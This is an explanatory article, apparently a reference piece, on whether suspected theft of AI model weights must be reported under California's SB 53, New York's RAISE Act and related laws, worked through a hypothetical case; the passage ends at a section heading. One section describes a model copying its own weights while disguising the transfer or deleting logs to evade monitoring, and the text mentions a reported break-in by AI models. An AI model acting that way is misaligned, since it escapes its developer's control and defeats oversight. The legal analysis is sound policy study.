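# Reporting suspected but unconfirmed theft of AI model weights under incident laws

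## Suspected weight theft and the parts of a reporting duty

Incident reporting laws for artificial intelligence (AI) require the developers of the most capable models to tell public authorities about certain failures and security breaches. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed such laws since 2024, and older American rules on securities and cybersecurity can apply to the same events. These breaches include the theft of a model's weights, the files that hold what the model has learned. The duty to report is less clear when theft is only suspected, meaning that there is evidence someone may have copied the weights but the developer can neither confirm the copying nor rule it out. Whether the developer must still report, to whom and by when depends on each law's wording.

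Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organization RAND, treats them as the product of all of a model's expensive inputs, namely data, algorithms and computing power. Reported training costs were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Whoever copies the weights gets the result without paying for the training. According to RAND, a thief then needs only computing power to run the model and the model's architecture, the structure that engineers fix before training. RAND put the cost of running the model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a piece of a word), and the thief might work out the architecture from the weights themselves.

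The thief also escapes the developer's controls. Many of the safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests are in the weights, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that an adversary could remove them and redistribute the unrestricted model at scale. Nobody can undo such a release, and the same is true when developers publish weights on purpose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that hosting sites can take those files down, but anyone who has already downloaded them keeps a working copy.

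Weights are computer files, so a thief can copy them without removing them or changing how the developer's model works. Exfiltration, the unauthorized copying of data out of its owner's systems, therefore shows up only in traces such as records of who logged in, which files they opened and how much data left the network.

### Why the evidence stays partial

Those traces are often poor. An intruder with stolen credentials logs in as an employee, so the records look like that employee's normal work. If the intruder encrypts the outgoing traffic, a network log may still show its volume and destination, but not whether the data were model weights. Sometimes there is no log, because companies delete old logs to save space or because logging systems break. Cybersecurity Dive reported that a software bug caused Microsoft to lose some of its customers' security logs over more than two weeks in September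 2024.

One missing day of traffic logs can hide the transfer of a complete copy of a one-terabyte model. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, which take 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours, to send at 100 megabits per second, an ordinary speed for an office connection. RAND describes the weights of frontier models as reaching terabytes and regards their size as an advantage for the defender, since large transfers are easier to notice. But that size helps only a developer that was measuring its traffic the whole time.

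The best-documented parallel involves a cryptographic signing key rather than model weights. In June 2023 the US State Department noticed odd access to its email, which ran on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft traced the access to a hacking group, linked to China, that was forging login tokens with a signing key Microsoft had created in 2016. How the group got the key is still unclear. The US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) recounts that Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses, from a malicious insider to a quantum computer, assigned a team to each, and was still working on them nine months later.

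Microsoft wrote in *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) that the key had probably leaked into a crash dump, a snapshot of a failed program's memory, and that the hackers had reached it in 2021 or later through an engineer's compromised account. Microsoft had no logs of the exfiltration because it had not kept them under its retention policies. In March 2024 it corrected the post to say that it had never found a crash dump containing the key. The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that Microsoft did not know how the hackers had stolen the key, and that it was still unresolved whether they had taken other keys.

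Even so, Microsoft was sure of the theft itself, but only because the hackers used the key against its own customers. A theft of weights may never produce that kind of evidence, because the thief can run them on private machines without touching the developer's systems again. If the copy surfaces in public, the developer can try to trace its origin. Researchers are developing methods to mark weights with hidden patterns or to infer whether one model descends from another, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes making such techniques survive changes to the model as an open problem.

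The same report found no confirmed, publicly documented case of weight theft as of December 2025. RAND, using a broader category, counts at least one irreversible leak of a model that ranked among the best of its day, and arguably a second, and cites press coverage of models from Meta and Mistral. Those leaks became known because the files circulated openly. A theft by a spy agency that kept its copy secret would appear in neither count, so the absence of confirmed thefts is weak evidence that none has happened.

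### Access, copying and harm

People often conflate unauthorized access, copying and harm when they talk about "stolen weights", but a developer can know about one without knowing about the others. Unauthorized access means that someone without permission got into the system where the weights are stored. Copying means that someone transferred the weights out of that system. Harm means that something bad happened as a result, such as someone using the stolen model in an attack that injured people.

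Access is usually the easiest to establish, because it happens on the developer's own machines. Copying happens at the edge of the network, where the evidence depends on traffic logs. Any harm would occur elsewhere, perhaps years later. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) applied a set of criteria for escalating incidents to international authorities to ten real incidents. They identified cases in which the developer can see the triggering event, such as weight exfiltration, but not the damage, which occurs outside its systems. They argue for "pre-harm triggers", a short list of events that authorities should hear about whether or not anyone has yet been hurt, modelled on the World Health Organization's rule that a single case of smallpox requires notification.

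*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compared the definitions in use and found that some count only realized harm, while others also count events that could have caused it. Laws differ on whether to impose a harm requirement, under which an incident counts only if it has led to a listed harm. California's SB 53, for example, makes weight theft reportable only if it results in death or bodily injury. A harm requirement adds a second unknown in cases of suspected theft, because a developer that cannot tell whether anyone has its weights will have difficulty finding out how they have been used.

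Weight theft is also distinct from distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of someone else's, without needing access to the other model's weights. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) covers a warning in which US agencies accused six China-based firms of distillation.

### The parts of a reporting duty

A law that says "report incidents within 72 hours" sounds simple, but it leaves open what counts as an incident, how sure the company has to be, and when the 72 hours start. The US government ran into this when it tried to tidy up its own rules. Simon, Ridgway and colleagues (2023), in *Federal Report Proposes Harmonization of Divergent Cyber Incident Reporting Regimes*, summarize a Department of Homeland Security study that counted 45 separate federal requirements to report cyber incidents, administered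 by 22 agencies. The requirements differed in nearly every component. For suspected theft it helps to take a duty apart into five:

- **Triggering event:** what must have happened in the world. It may be access, copying or harm, or some combination, and a harm requirement belongs here.
- **Knowledge standard:** how sure the developer must be of the triggering event before the duty begins.
- **Reporting clock:** the time allowed for a report, and the moment from which it runs.
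- **Recipient:** who gets the report, for instance a state emergency office, a federal agency or the investing public.
- **Penalty:** what the developer risks if it reports late or not at all.

Suspected theft is difficult mostly because of the knowledge standard. Some of the federal rules start the reporting clock when the company discovers an incident. Others use a reasonableness test, so a company cannot delay the duty by refusing to draw the obvious conclusion. A third wording is harder to trigger because it waits until the company "makes the determination" that an incident is reportable, which leaves the judgment largely to the company. A developer with a suspicious login and a gap in its logs might have to report under a reasonableness test but not under a determination test, even though the evidence is the same.

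*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) describes an even lower threshold in South Korean guidance for the financial sector, where a concern that an incident may occur is enough by itself to require a report to the supervisor. Under wording like that, whether copying took place would hardly affect the duty to report.

How strict a reporting deadline is depends on what starts the clock as well as how long it runs. Simon and colleagues report that the US Department of Energy allows one hour, but only from the determination that an incident is reportable. Consumer privacy rules allow between a week and two months, counted from discovery. If a company investigates for a year without reaching a conclusion, the one-hour clock may never start, while the two-month clock could have run out long before. The Department of Homeland Security study proposed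 a common rule of 72 hours from the time a company "reasonably believes that a reportable cyber incident has occurred", and its model definition explicitly included incidents still under investigation.

One event can call for several reports. A telephone company whose outage also exposes customer records has to tell the Federal Communications Commission about the outage and law enforcement about the records. Who receives a report also affects what a company is willing to write in it. In the study, firms said they feared that what they reported would be disclosed, since agencies protect it to different degrees.

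Penalties can work against the purpose of a reporting duty. A fine for failing to report encourages a company to report, but if the report can be used as evidence against it, its lawyers have a reason to conclude that nothing reportable happened. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, India's guidelines provide for a national AI incident database in which reporting carries no threat of penalty, and India is the only jurisdiction in the sample to treat the lack of a consequence as a design choice.

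### The 2023 intrusion into OpenAI

In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems. The public learned of it in July 2024 from a New York Times article, which The Star also ran as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). Two anonymous sources familiar with the incident told the Times that the hacker had taken details from a forum where employees discussed the company's latest technologies. The hacker did not get into the systems where OpenAI houses and builds its AI.

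According to that account, the hacker gained unauthorized access and copied know-how, but not weights. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) explain why know-how is harder to guard. A developer can keep weights on a few secured servers, but design ideas are spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, and someone can pass one on in a short conversation. However, a thief who steals an idea must still train a model to use it, whereas stolen weights are ready to run.

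OpenAI's executives told employees about the hack at an all-hands meeting in April 2023, but the company did not tell the public, the FBI or any other law enforcement body. According to the two sources, this was because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners, and because the executives saw no danger to national security. They believed the hacker was a private person with no known ties to any foreign state.

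Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a technical program manager at OpenAI, disagreed that the matter was small. He wrote to the board that the company was not doing enough to stop the Chinese government and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI later dismissed him. He called the dismissal politically motivated, but the company denied that his security concerns had led to it and disputed many of his later claims about its work.

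No AI-specific incident law was in force at the time. The EU AI Act entered into force in 2024, and California enacted SB 53 in 2025. The decision therefore shows roughly what a developer does when the choice is left to its own judgment. That judgment rested partly on a belief about who the hacker was, which a company often cannot check. About fifteen months passed between the staff meeting and the newspaper story.

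### The test case

OpenAI's executives seem to have known what the hacker took. In the invented case below, the developer doesn't know what the intruder took, and the intrusion involves model weights instead of the chat forum. The developer is large, meaning it has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and has over $500 million in annual revenue. Its shares trade in the United States, it does business in the European Union, and it has signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a 2025 document on how developers can comply with the AI Act.

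| Day | What happens | Unauthorized access | Copying | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | An alert shows an engineer's credentials in use from an unknown machine | Suspected | No direct evidence | None known |
| 3 | The developer confirms unauthorized access to the weight store and finds that nine days of outbound-traffic logs are missing | Established | Possible | None known |
| 20 | A government agency tells the developer that it suspects copying | Established | Suspected | None known |
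| 60 | The developer closes its inquiry without a finding | Established | Neither established nor ruled out | None known |

The alert on Day 0 could still have an innocent explanation, such as an engineer with a new laptop. By Day 3 that explanation has been ruled out, and the nine days of missing logs cover enough time for someone to have copied the weights. Copying a terabyte takes 22 hours at 100 megabits per second, and over nine days a little more than 10 megabits per second would have been enough.

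The agency's message on Day 20 is harder to weigh. Governments hold classified intelligence on hacking groups, so the suspicion may rest on good evidence that the developer cannot see. But the agency does not say that copying took place, and the developer has no way to test what it was told. When the inquiry closes on Day 60, the logs are still missing and no copy of the model has turned up.

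## California's SB 53 and its requirement of death or injury

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025. It requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Theft of model weights counts as one only if it causes death or bodily injury. A developer therefore does not have to report even a proven theft that has hurt nobody, and almost never has to report a suspected one.

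### The four kinds of incident

The definition is in section 22757.11(d) of the state's Business and Professions Code. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the enacted law, lists four kinds of incident:

| Clause | Event | Further condition |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or exfiltration | Death or bodily injury as a result |
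| Catastrophe | A catastrophic risk materializes | Harm as a result |
| Loss of control | Loss of control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury as a result |
| Deception | A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring | Materially increased catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to elicit the behavior |

The weights clause joins access, modification and exfiltration with "or", so any one of them satisfies the first half of the definition. A developer that has confirmed an intruder in its weight store therefore does not have to determine whether the intruder copied anything. It could still dispute whether the intruder had access to "the model weights", since someone who got into the storage system but found only encrypted files arguably never had access to the weights themselves.

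The second half is much harder to meet, because the access, modification or exfiltration must result in "death or bodily injury". The clause sets no minimum number of victims and does not require the injury to be serious, so one person with a minor wound would be enough. Damage to property does not count. If thieves used a stolen model to shut down a bank's computers for a week and nobody got hurt, the theft would not be reportable under this clause.

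Doubt about whether the weights were copied also makes it harder to establish what caused an injury. An intruder can injure people without copying the weights by tampering with the model, for example so that it gives hospital staff the wrong doses. Otherwise, the intruder has to take the weights, someone has to run them, and that use has to contribute to an injury. The developer would have to trace these steps without access to the systems running the copy.

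The injury condition most naturally applies to all three events in the series, not just exfiltration, because it follows "the model weights of a frontier model", which is the object of all three nouns. The drafting history described below supports this reading. If the condition applied only to exfiltration, access would be reportable even without injury. The condition is easy to miss. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a forum post written soon after the signing, omits it from the short summary at the top but includes it in the longer one.

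The catastrophe clause is no easier to meet. The statute defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model will materially contribute to a very large loss. To be large enough, the loss must either kill or seriously injure over 50 people or destroy, damage or take property worth over $1 billion. It must also come from a single incident in which a frontier model does one of three things:

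- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

The theft itself does not meet this definition if the thief is human, because the incident has to involve a frontier model doing one of the three things. If an AI agent broke in on its own, a lawyer would have a better argument that the theft qualifies. "Storage" covers the safekeeping of weights, "property" includes intangible property, and a frontier model's weights may well be worth more than $1 billion. The developer could reply that it still has its weights and has lost nothing. A fall in the company's share price would not count as property damage, because the statute excludes lost equity value.

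### A model that copies its own weights

Only the deception clause does not require harm. This clause matters for model weights because a model might copy its own weights, which researchers call self-exfiltration.

Suppose a developer's model is working as a coding agent and sends its own weights to an outside server. If it does so openly, with an ordinary command that appears in the logs, the clause does not apply because the model has deceived nobody. If it labels the transfer as a routine backup or deletes the log entries afterwards, it has used deception to subvert monitoring, and the developer would have to decide whether the episode demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". A hidden copy on someone else's server could well qualify, since evading the developer's control is one of the three listed behaviors. But the definition of catastrophic risk still includes the threshold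 of 50 people or $1 billion, and a developer could argue that the model is too weak to contribute to a loss of that size.

The exception for tests covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", such as an exercise meant to induce a model to escape. An escape attempt during an ordinary programming benchmark or real work would fall outside the exception.

The clause also applies whether or not the copy succeeded, because it covers the use of deceptive techniques and not their outcome. A developer could therefore have to report an attempt without ever finding out whether a copy exists. The developer probably has to file a report if its own model copies the weights and wipes the logs, but if a foreign agent does the same thing, the developer owes California no report until someone is hurt.

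### "Discovering" an incident

A frontier developer must report an incident to the Office within 15 days of "discovering" it. The statute defines "deploy", "property" and "model weight", but not "discovering". The 15 days could start when the developer actually knew of the incident, or when a reasonably careful developer would have known.

There are arguments for both readings. The legislature used a lower standard, "reasonable cause to believe", in the whistleblower part of the same act, so it could have used that standard for incident reports. On the other hand, the act "shall be liberally construed to effectuate its purposes", and one of those purposes is timely reporting. The statute also lets a developer amend its report when it learns more, which suggests the first version can be incomplete.

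The choice between the two readings matters less for stolen weights than it might seem, because the developer has to discover the whole incident, including the injury. A developer that has proof of theft but knows of no victim has not discovered a critical safety incident under the first reading. It probably hasn't under the second either, unless it ignored signs that the stolen model had hurt someone.

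SB 53 also requires a developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours of learning that a critical safety incident could imminently kill or seriously injure someone. This duty applies only to critical safety incidents, so under the weights clause it begins only after the theft has injured someone and threatens to injure more people. The duty is more useful under the deception clause, where the developer can be required to give a warning before anyone is hurt.

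The Office may designate a substantially equivalent or stricter federal reporting rule that developers can follow instead. A developer that chose this route would violate SB 53 if it failed to meet the federal rule's requirements. A federal rule that covered theft without injury could therefore bind the developers that opted into it.

### Penalties

A large frontier developer that fails to report an incident faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty. Since "large" means more than $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum for a single violation is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue even for the smallest such developer. The statute does not specify whether each additional day without a report is a new violation.

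Smaller frontier developers must report critical safety incidents by the same deadlines as large ones, but the penalty section does not mention them. A startup that has trained a model above the computing threshold and earns $400 million a year would break the law by hiding such an incident, but SB 53 provides no fine for that violation.

### How the injury requirement got into the bill

California's legislature had earlier passed a much stricter rule in SB 1047, a 2024 bill also by State Senator Scott Wiener. It required reports of "artificial intelligence safety incidents". The final text (California Legislature, *California Senate Bill SB1047*, 2024) defined such an incident as one that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm occurring" in any of several ways, including "theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorized access, or escape" of the model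 weights. Critical harm meant, roughly, mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

SB 1047 therefore required developers to report a theft that raised the risk of harm, even if nobody had been hurt. It also covered unconfirmed incidents, because the 72-hour deadline for reporting to the Attorney General ran from when the developer learned of an incident or of "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one had occurred. The wording about stolen weights had been in the bill since at least June 2024, when it appeared in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024).

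Newsom vetoed SB 1047. In the part of his veto message that the committee later quoted, he objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models whether or not they were used in risky settings, and that it lacked a basis in empirical evidence. He did not mention incident reporting in that part. He then convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report recommended a system for reporting adverse events.

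SB 53 began the next session as a bill about a public computing cluster and whistleblowers. In July 2025 Wiener announced, in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, that the bill would also impose transparency rules on the largest AI companies. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), written for a hearing on July 16, reproduces that version. Its clause on model weights covered unauthorized access, modification and exfiltration, and did not mention death or injury. It would have required a developer to report a confirmed intrusion into its weight store to the Attorney General within 15 days.

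The committee added the 24-hour warning, partly because New York's RAISE Act set a much shorter deadline than the bill's 15 days. The weights clause did not yet require death or injury, so the 24-hour duty would have covered a developer that learned thieves were about to use its stolen model in an attack. When that requirement was later added to the definition, the 24-hour duty became much weaker, although its wording stayed the same.

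That happened in amendments dated September 5. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) for the hearing on September 11 lists the changes, among them a reduction of some kinds of critical safety incident to "those that actually result in harm". Several other provisions shrank at the same time:

| Provision | July 2025 | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Weights clause | No harm needed | Death or bodily injury |
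| Loss-of-control clause | Death, injury or property damage | Death or bodily injury |
| Deception clause | Any such deception outside a test | Only if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk |
| Highest penalty | $10 million, for repeated knowing violations that create serious risk | $1 million |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents |

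(The July penalty was one of the committee's proposed amendments; the bill had previously left the amount open.)

The committee's September analysis says the whole package is meant "to address opposition concerns", but doesn't explain why stolen weights in particular should have to cause injury first. The floor analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), quotes Wiener describing the bill as covering "carefully defined critical safety incidents", which doesn't explain much either. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening of the law to tech industry lobbying.

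The industry's letters give some idea of the concerns. In July the California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups asked the legislature to remove "vague triggers" and to allow time for investigation, because "all facts may not be known within 15 days of discovery". They also argued that a developer cannot be expected to report incidents in systems that other companies have built on its model. An injury condition makes the trigger less vague and fixes a problem with the July wording, under which an employee opening the wrong folder would have been a reportable incident. But SB 1047 had already solved that problem by counting only incidents that raised the risk of serious harm. In September, after the amendments, the same groups repeated their complaint about time for investigation and asked for 60 days to correct violations before any fine.

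The choice has since drawn criticism. In *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Pho (2026) reports that the law did not cover the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, and that Wiener calls this gap a mistake. OpenAI has also asked the state to strengthen the law, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

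### The developer's own framework

Other parts of SB 53 might still bring a suspected theft to light. A large frontier developer must publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework", a document describing how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover the cybersecurity practices that protect unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer, and how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents.

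The developer largely decides what to promise. The July version of the bill would have required it to state "who the large developer will notify" after an incident, and on what timeline, but the enacted law requires only a description of the developer's approach. Even the July wording concerned critical safety incidents, a term that would now exclude a theft without injury.

If a developer's framework promises to tell the government about suspected theft, that promise is enforceable, because failing to comply with the framework carries the same penalty of up to $1 million. Whether Anthropic, OpenAI or Google must notify anyone on this basis depends on the exact wording of its framework. A promise to report "suspected exfiltration of model weights" would create a duty that the statute lacks, whereas one to report "critical safety incidents" would only repeat the statute. A general commitment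 to work with the authorities would be hard to enforce. A developer can also change its framework, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change.

If the developer's framework commits it to keeping complete records of outgoing traffic, nine missing days of logs may be a violation even if nobody took the weights. The Attorney General could seek a penalty for that. But SB 53 has no general duty to report one's own violations, so the Attorney General would first have to find out about the gap some other way.

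The law's regular reports do not have to cover suspected theft either. Large developers send the Office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, by default every three months, but someone else's use of stolen weights is not internal use. With each new frontier model, they also publish a transparency report that summarizes risk assessments and steps taken under the framework. A suspected theft of an earlier model could be relevant to those steps, but the report is not required to mention it.

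### "We have no evidence that weights were taken"

A developer that does speak publicly is bound by SB 53's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its frontier models or its management of that risk. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they have implemented and complied with their framework. The ban does not apply to a statement made in good faith that "was reasonable under the circumstances".

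Companies that have suffered an intrusion often announce that they have no evidence of data theft. Whether that announcement would be legal under SB 53 depends first on whether the ban covers that kind of statement. A bare remark about an intrusion may not be about catastrophic risk. But a large developer's framework must address the security of its weights, so a statement that the weights are safe is at least arguably a statement about how well the framework is working.

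Whether the "no evidence" sentence is misleading depends on what the developer knows. After the first alert in the test case, it would be fair, though premature. By Day 3, the developer may still have no direct evidence of copying, but nine days of traffic logs, the main place to look for it, are missing. A reader would take the sentence to mean that someone had looked and found nothing. After the government agency's message on Day 20, the sentence becomes hard to defend unless the agency's suspicion doesn't count as evidence.

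A developer could more accurately say that an intruder reached the system that holds its weights, that some of its records are missing, and that it cannot tell whether anything was copied. If it published this in good faith, it would face little risk under the ban. It could also publish nothing, because the ban covers false and misleading statements, not silence about an incident that is not reportable.

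Some commenters on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* raised this problem. One argued that the ban encourages companies to avoid talking about catastrophic risk, since silence is safer than a statement a court might find misleading. Others replied that good faith would be hard to disprove in court, and that the law requires companies to publish their frameworks and risk assessments anyway. The second reply is reasonable for catastrophic risk in general but much weaker for a suspected theft, because none of the required documents has to mention one.

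### Employees who know about the suspicion

The remaining way to report a suspected theft is through the people who investigated the intrusion. SB 53 protects "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The developer may not punish them for giving certain information to the Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The list does not include journalists or the Office of Emergency Services, although any member of the public may report a critical safety incident to that office.

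The employee needs only "reasonable cause to believe" what they report, so a well-founded suspicion is enough. But the information must indicate either that the developer has violated SB 53's transparency rules or that a catastrophic risk from its activities creates a "specific and substantial danger" to people's health or safety.

Failing to report a theft that injured nobody is not a violation, so an employee who reports only that failure may not be protected under the first heading. They would have a stronger claim if the company had also violated its framework or issued a misleading denial. Under the second heading, they could argue that careless storage of a dangerous model is an activity of the developer, and that a probable theft makes the danger specific. The company could answer that the danger now comes from the thief. The wording could support either position, so an employee deciding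 whether to risk their job can't be sure of protection.

The whistleblower chapter has its own, broader definition of a critical safety incident, which includes access to or exfiltration of weights that results in death, injury, or "damage to, or loss of, property". But this definition only helps determine which employees are covered, and does not extend the developer's duty to report.

The September amendments removed contractors from the whistleblower protection. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that outside auditors and red-teamers, who test models by attacking them, would lose it. So would staff at the security firms that companies often hire to investigate break-ins, who might know more about the missing logs than any employee. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticizes the late amendments for narrowing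 who qualifies. California's general whistleblower law still protects employees outside the covered group when they report legal violations.

Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for the same two kinds of concern. The person who uses it gets monthly updates on the investigation, and officers and directors, except any who are accused, see the disclosures and responses at least quarterly. This could at least bring a suspected theft to the board's attention. In the 2023 OpenAI case, Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote to the board under his own name, but this did not lead to a report to the authorities.

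### The test case under SB 53

The hypothetical developer is a large frontier developer, so every part of SB 53 applies to it. The table compares the enacted law with the two earlier texts, assuming a human intruder is responsible.

| Day | SB 53 as enacted | SB 53 in July 2025 | SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: suspicious login | No report | No report yet | Probably no report yet |
| 3: access confirmed, logs missing | No report | Clock starts; report due by Day 18 | Report due by Day 6, if the access demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm |
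| 20: agency suspects copying | No report | Report already due | If the clock had not started before, report due by Day 23 |
| 60: inquiry closes without a finding | No report | Earlier duty unaffected | Earlier duty unaffected |

The intrusion clearly qualifies under the July version, because access is enough and the developer confirmed it on Day 3. Under SB 1047, the developer might have argued that an intrusion with no sign of copying did not "demonstrably" increase any risk. That argument would have been weak on Day 3, because nine days of logs were missing, and weaker after the agency's message on Day 20.

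The enacted law does not require a report on any of the four days. Even proof on Day 20 that the weights were copied would not change this. The developer could tell the Office voluntarily, but its report might not be exempt from public records requests, because the exemption covers reports of critical safety incidents and a suspected theft may not be one.

The answer could change if one of the developer's own models had used the engineer's credentials and deleted the logs, so the investigators would need to check for this. If a model had done so, the deception clause could apply, and the 15 days would run from when they discovered it.

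It could also change much later. Suppose that on Day 200 the police arrest someone who used an AI model to plan a poisoning that put one person in hospital. The model behaves much like the developer's. If experts match its weights to the developer's, that would establish that someone copied them, but it would leave open whether the copy came from the intrusion on Day 0 and whether it contributed to the poisoning. If nobody can reach the server holding the weights, the developer may strongly suspect that its model was involved and still not have "discovered" a critical safety incident.

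## New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and most of Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027. Both give a frontier developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with California's 15 days. A "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred is enough to start the 72-hour period, even if the developer is not certain.

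Both laws use California's definition of a critical safety incident, which covers unauthorized access to model weights or their exfiltration only if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer therefore has to report suspected weight theft only if it has reason to believe that the intrusion hurt someone. An earlier version of the New York law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, had no such condition and would probably have required a report in the test case.

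### The two starting points of New York's clock

New York's reporting rule is in Article 44-B of its General Business Law. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), a developer must report within 72 hours "from a determination that a critical safety incident has occurred" or from "learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has.

A determination is the company's own conclusion. New York's Department of Financial Services, which will administer the RAISE Act, already uses the term in its cybersecurity rule for the companies it regulates. Big I New York's *Reporting Cybersecurity Incidents*, a guide for insurance agents, explains that the rule's 72 hours begin when the firm determines that an incident occurred. That could be when its technical staff confirm a hack or a supplier tells the firm about a breach.

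As under the federal rules described earlier, a company can delay a determination by keeping its inquiry open, but a reasonable belief depends only on the facts the company has learned. The 72 hours can therefore start before its lawyers receive the final forensic report.

The statute joins the two starting points with "or" and does not specify which one applies when they fall on different days. A developer could argue that it may choose, and that a report within 72 hours of its determination is on time no matter how long the determination took. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) quotes Hochul's approval message, which gives this argument some support because it mentions only the determination.

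But the argument is weak, because a company nearly always has grounds for a reasonable belief before it reaches a determination. If it could choose the later date, the reasonable-belief starting point would have almost no effect. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) also reports that legislators won the reasonable-belief wording in negotiations with the governor. A cautious developer would count from whichever date comes first.

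The statute doesn't define "reasonable belief", and it doesn't specify how probable an incident has to be or whose knowledge counts. If an engineer sees the decisive evidence on Friday evening and the legal department hears of it on Monday evening, the 72 hours may already be over. Section 1422 also doesn't require a developer to investigate, so a developer that stops looking may never learn enough to start the 72-hour period.

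The developer must report "any critical safety incident", and a reasonable belief that one has occurred only sets the deadline. On a strict reading, an attorney general who sued over a missing report would have to prove that an incident happened, which may be impossible if the case is never resolved. A court could instead hold that the belief itself creates the duty, since a developer has to decide within 72 hours and can't know by then how the facts will turn out. That reading fits the purpose of the wording better, but a developer facing a penalty would surely argue for the strict one.

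### What the developer must believe

Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026), an incident involving weights requires unauthorized access, modification or exfiltration "that results in death or bodily injury". The developer therefore needs grounds to believe both that someone accessed, modified or exfiltrated the weights without authorization and that this caused death or bodily injury.

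In the test case, the developer has established access by Day 3 but has no reason to think that anyone has been hurt. Better evidence of copying would not help, because there would still be no evidence of injury. A well-founded fear that the thieves will hurt someone later isn't enough either, since the belief must be that an incident "has occurred".

The lower standard does matter once there is a victim. The poisoning described earlier put one person in hospital and led to an arrest on Day 200. Suppose the police show the developer the suspect's saved conversations. The answers read like those of the developer's model, but they include instructions that the public version refuses to give, and the suspect followed them. The developer has never published the weights, and the intrusion on Day 0 is the only known chance anyone had to take them. By Day 205 its investigators think the suspect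 probably used a stolen copy, but they can't examine the weights on the server, which is abroad and out of reach.

New York's clock starts on Day 205, and the report is due by Day 208, because the developer has learned facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, even though it has not made a determination. Under California's SB 53, the developer could argue that it has not "discovered" an incident.

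Even here, three things are uncertain. The suspect's model might resemble the developer's because another company trained it by distillation. If it is a true copy, it might have come from a business partner who had permission to hold the weights. And the suspect might have carried out the poisoning without that model. If the developer puts the chance of the incriminating answer at 80% at each step, given the steps before, the chance that all three hold is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. At 70% each, it is about 34%. An investigator could consider each step likely but the whole account more likely false than true, and the statute sets no numerical threshold for comparing these probabilities.

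Tampering would leave less doubt. If an intruder altered a model that a hospital uses and a patient then got the wrong dose, the developer could compare the weights in use with a backup and ask the hospital what happened. The developer might have grounds for a reasonable belief within hours.

Like California, New York also requires developers to warn the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident could imminently kill or seriously injure someone. This duty begins when the developer "discovers" the danger, not when it has a "reasonable belief", so the more urgent warning may require more certainty than the ordinary report. In the poisoning case, if the person who sold the suspect the stolen copy were offering it to others, the developer might have to notify the state office within three days but could dispute that it had to warn the police within 24 hours.

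### The version signed in December 2025

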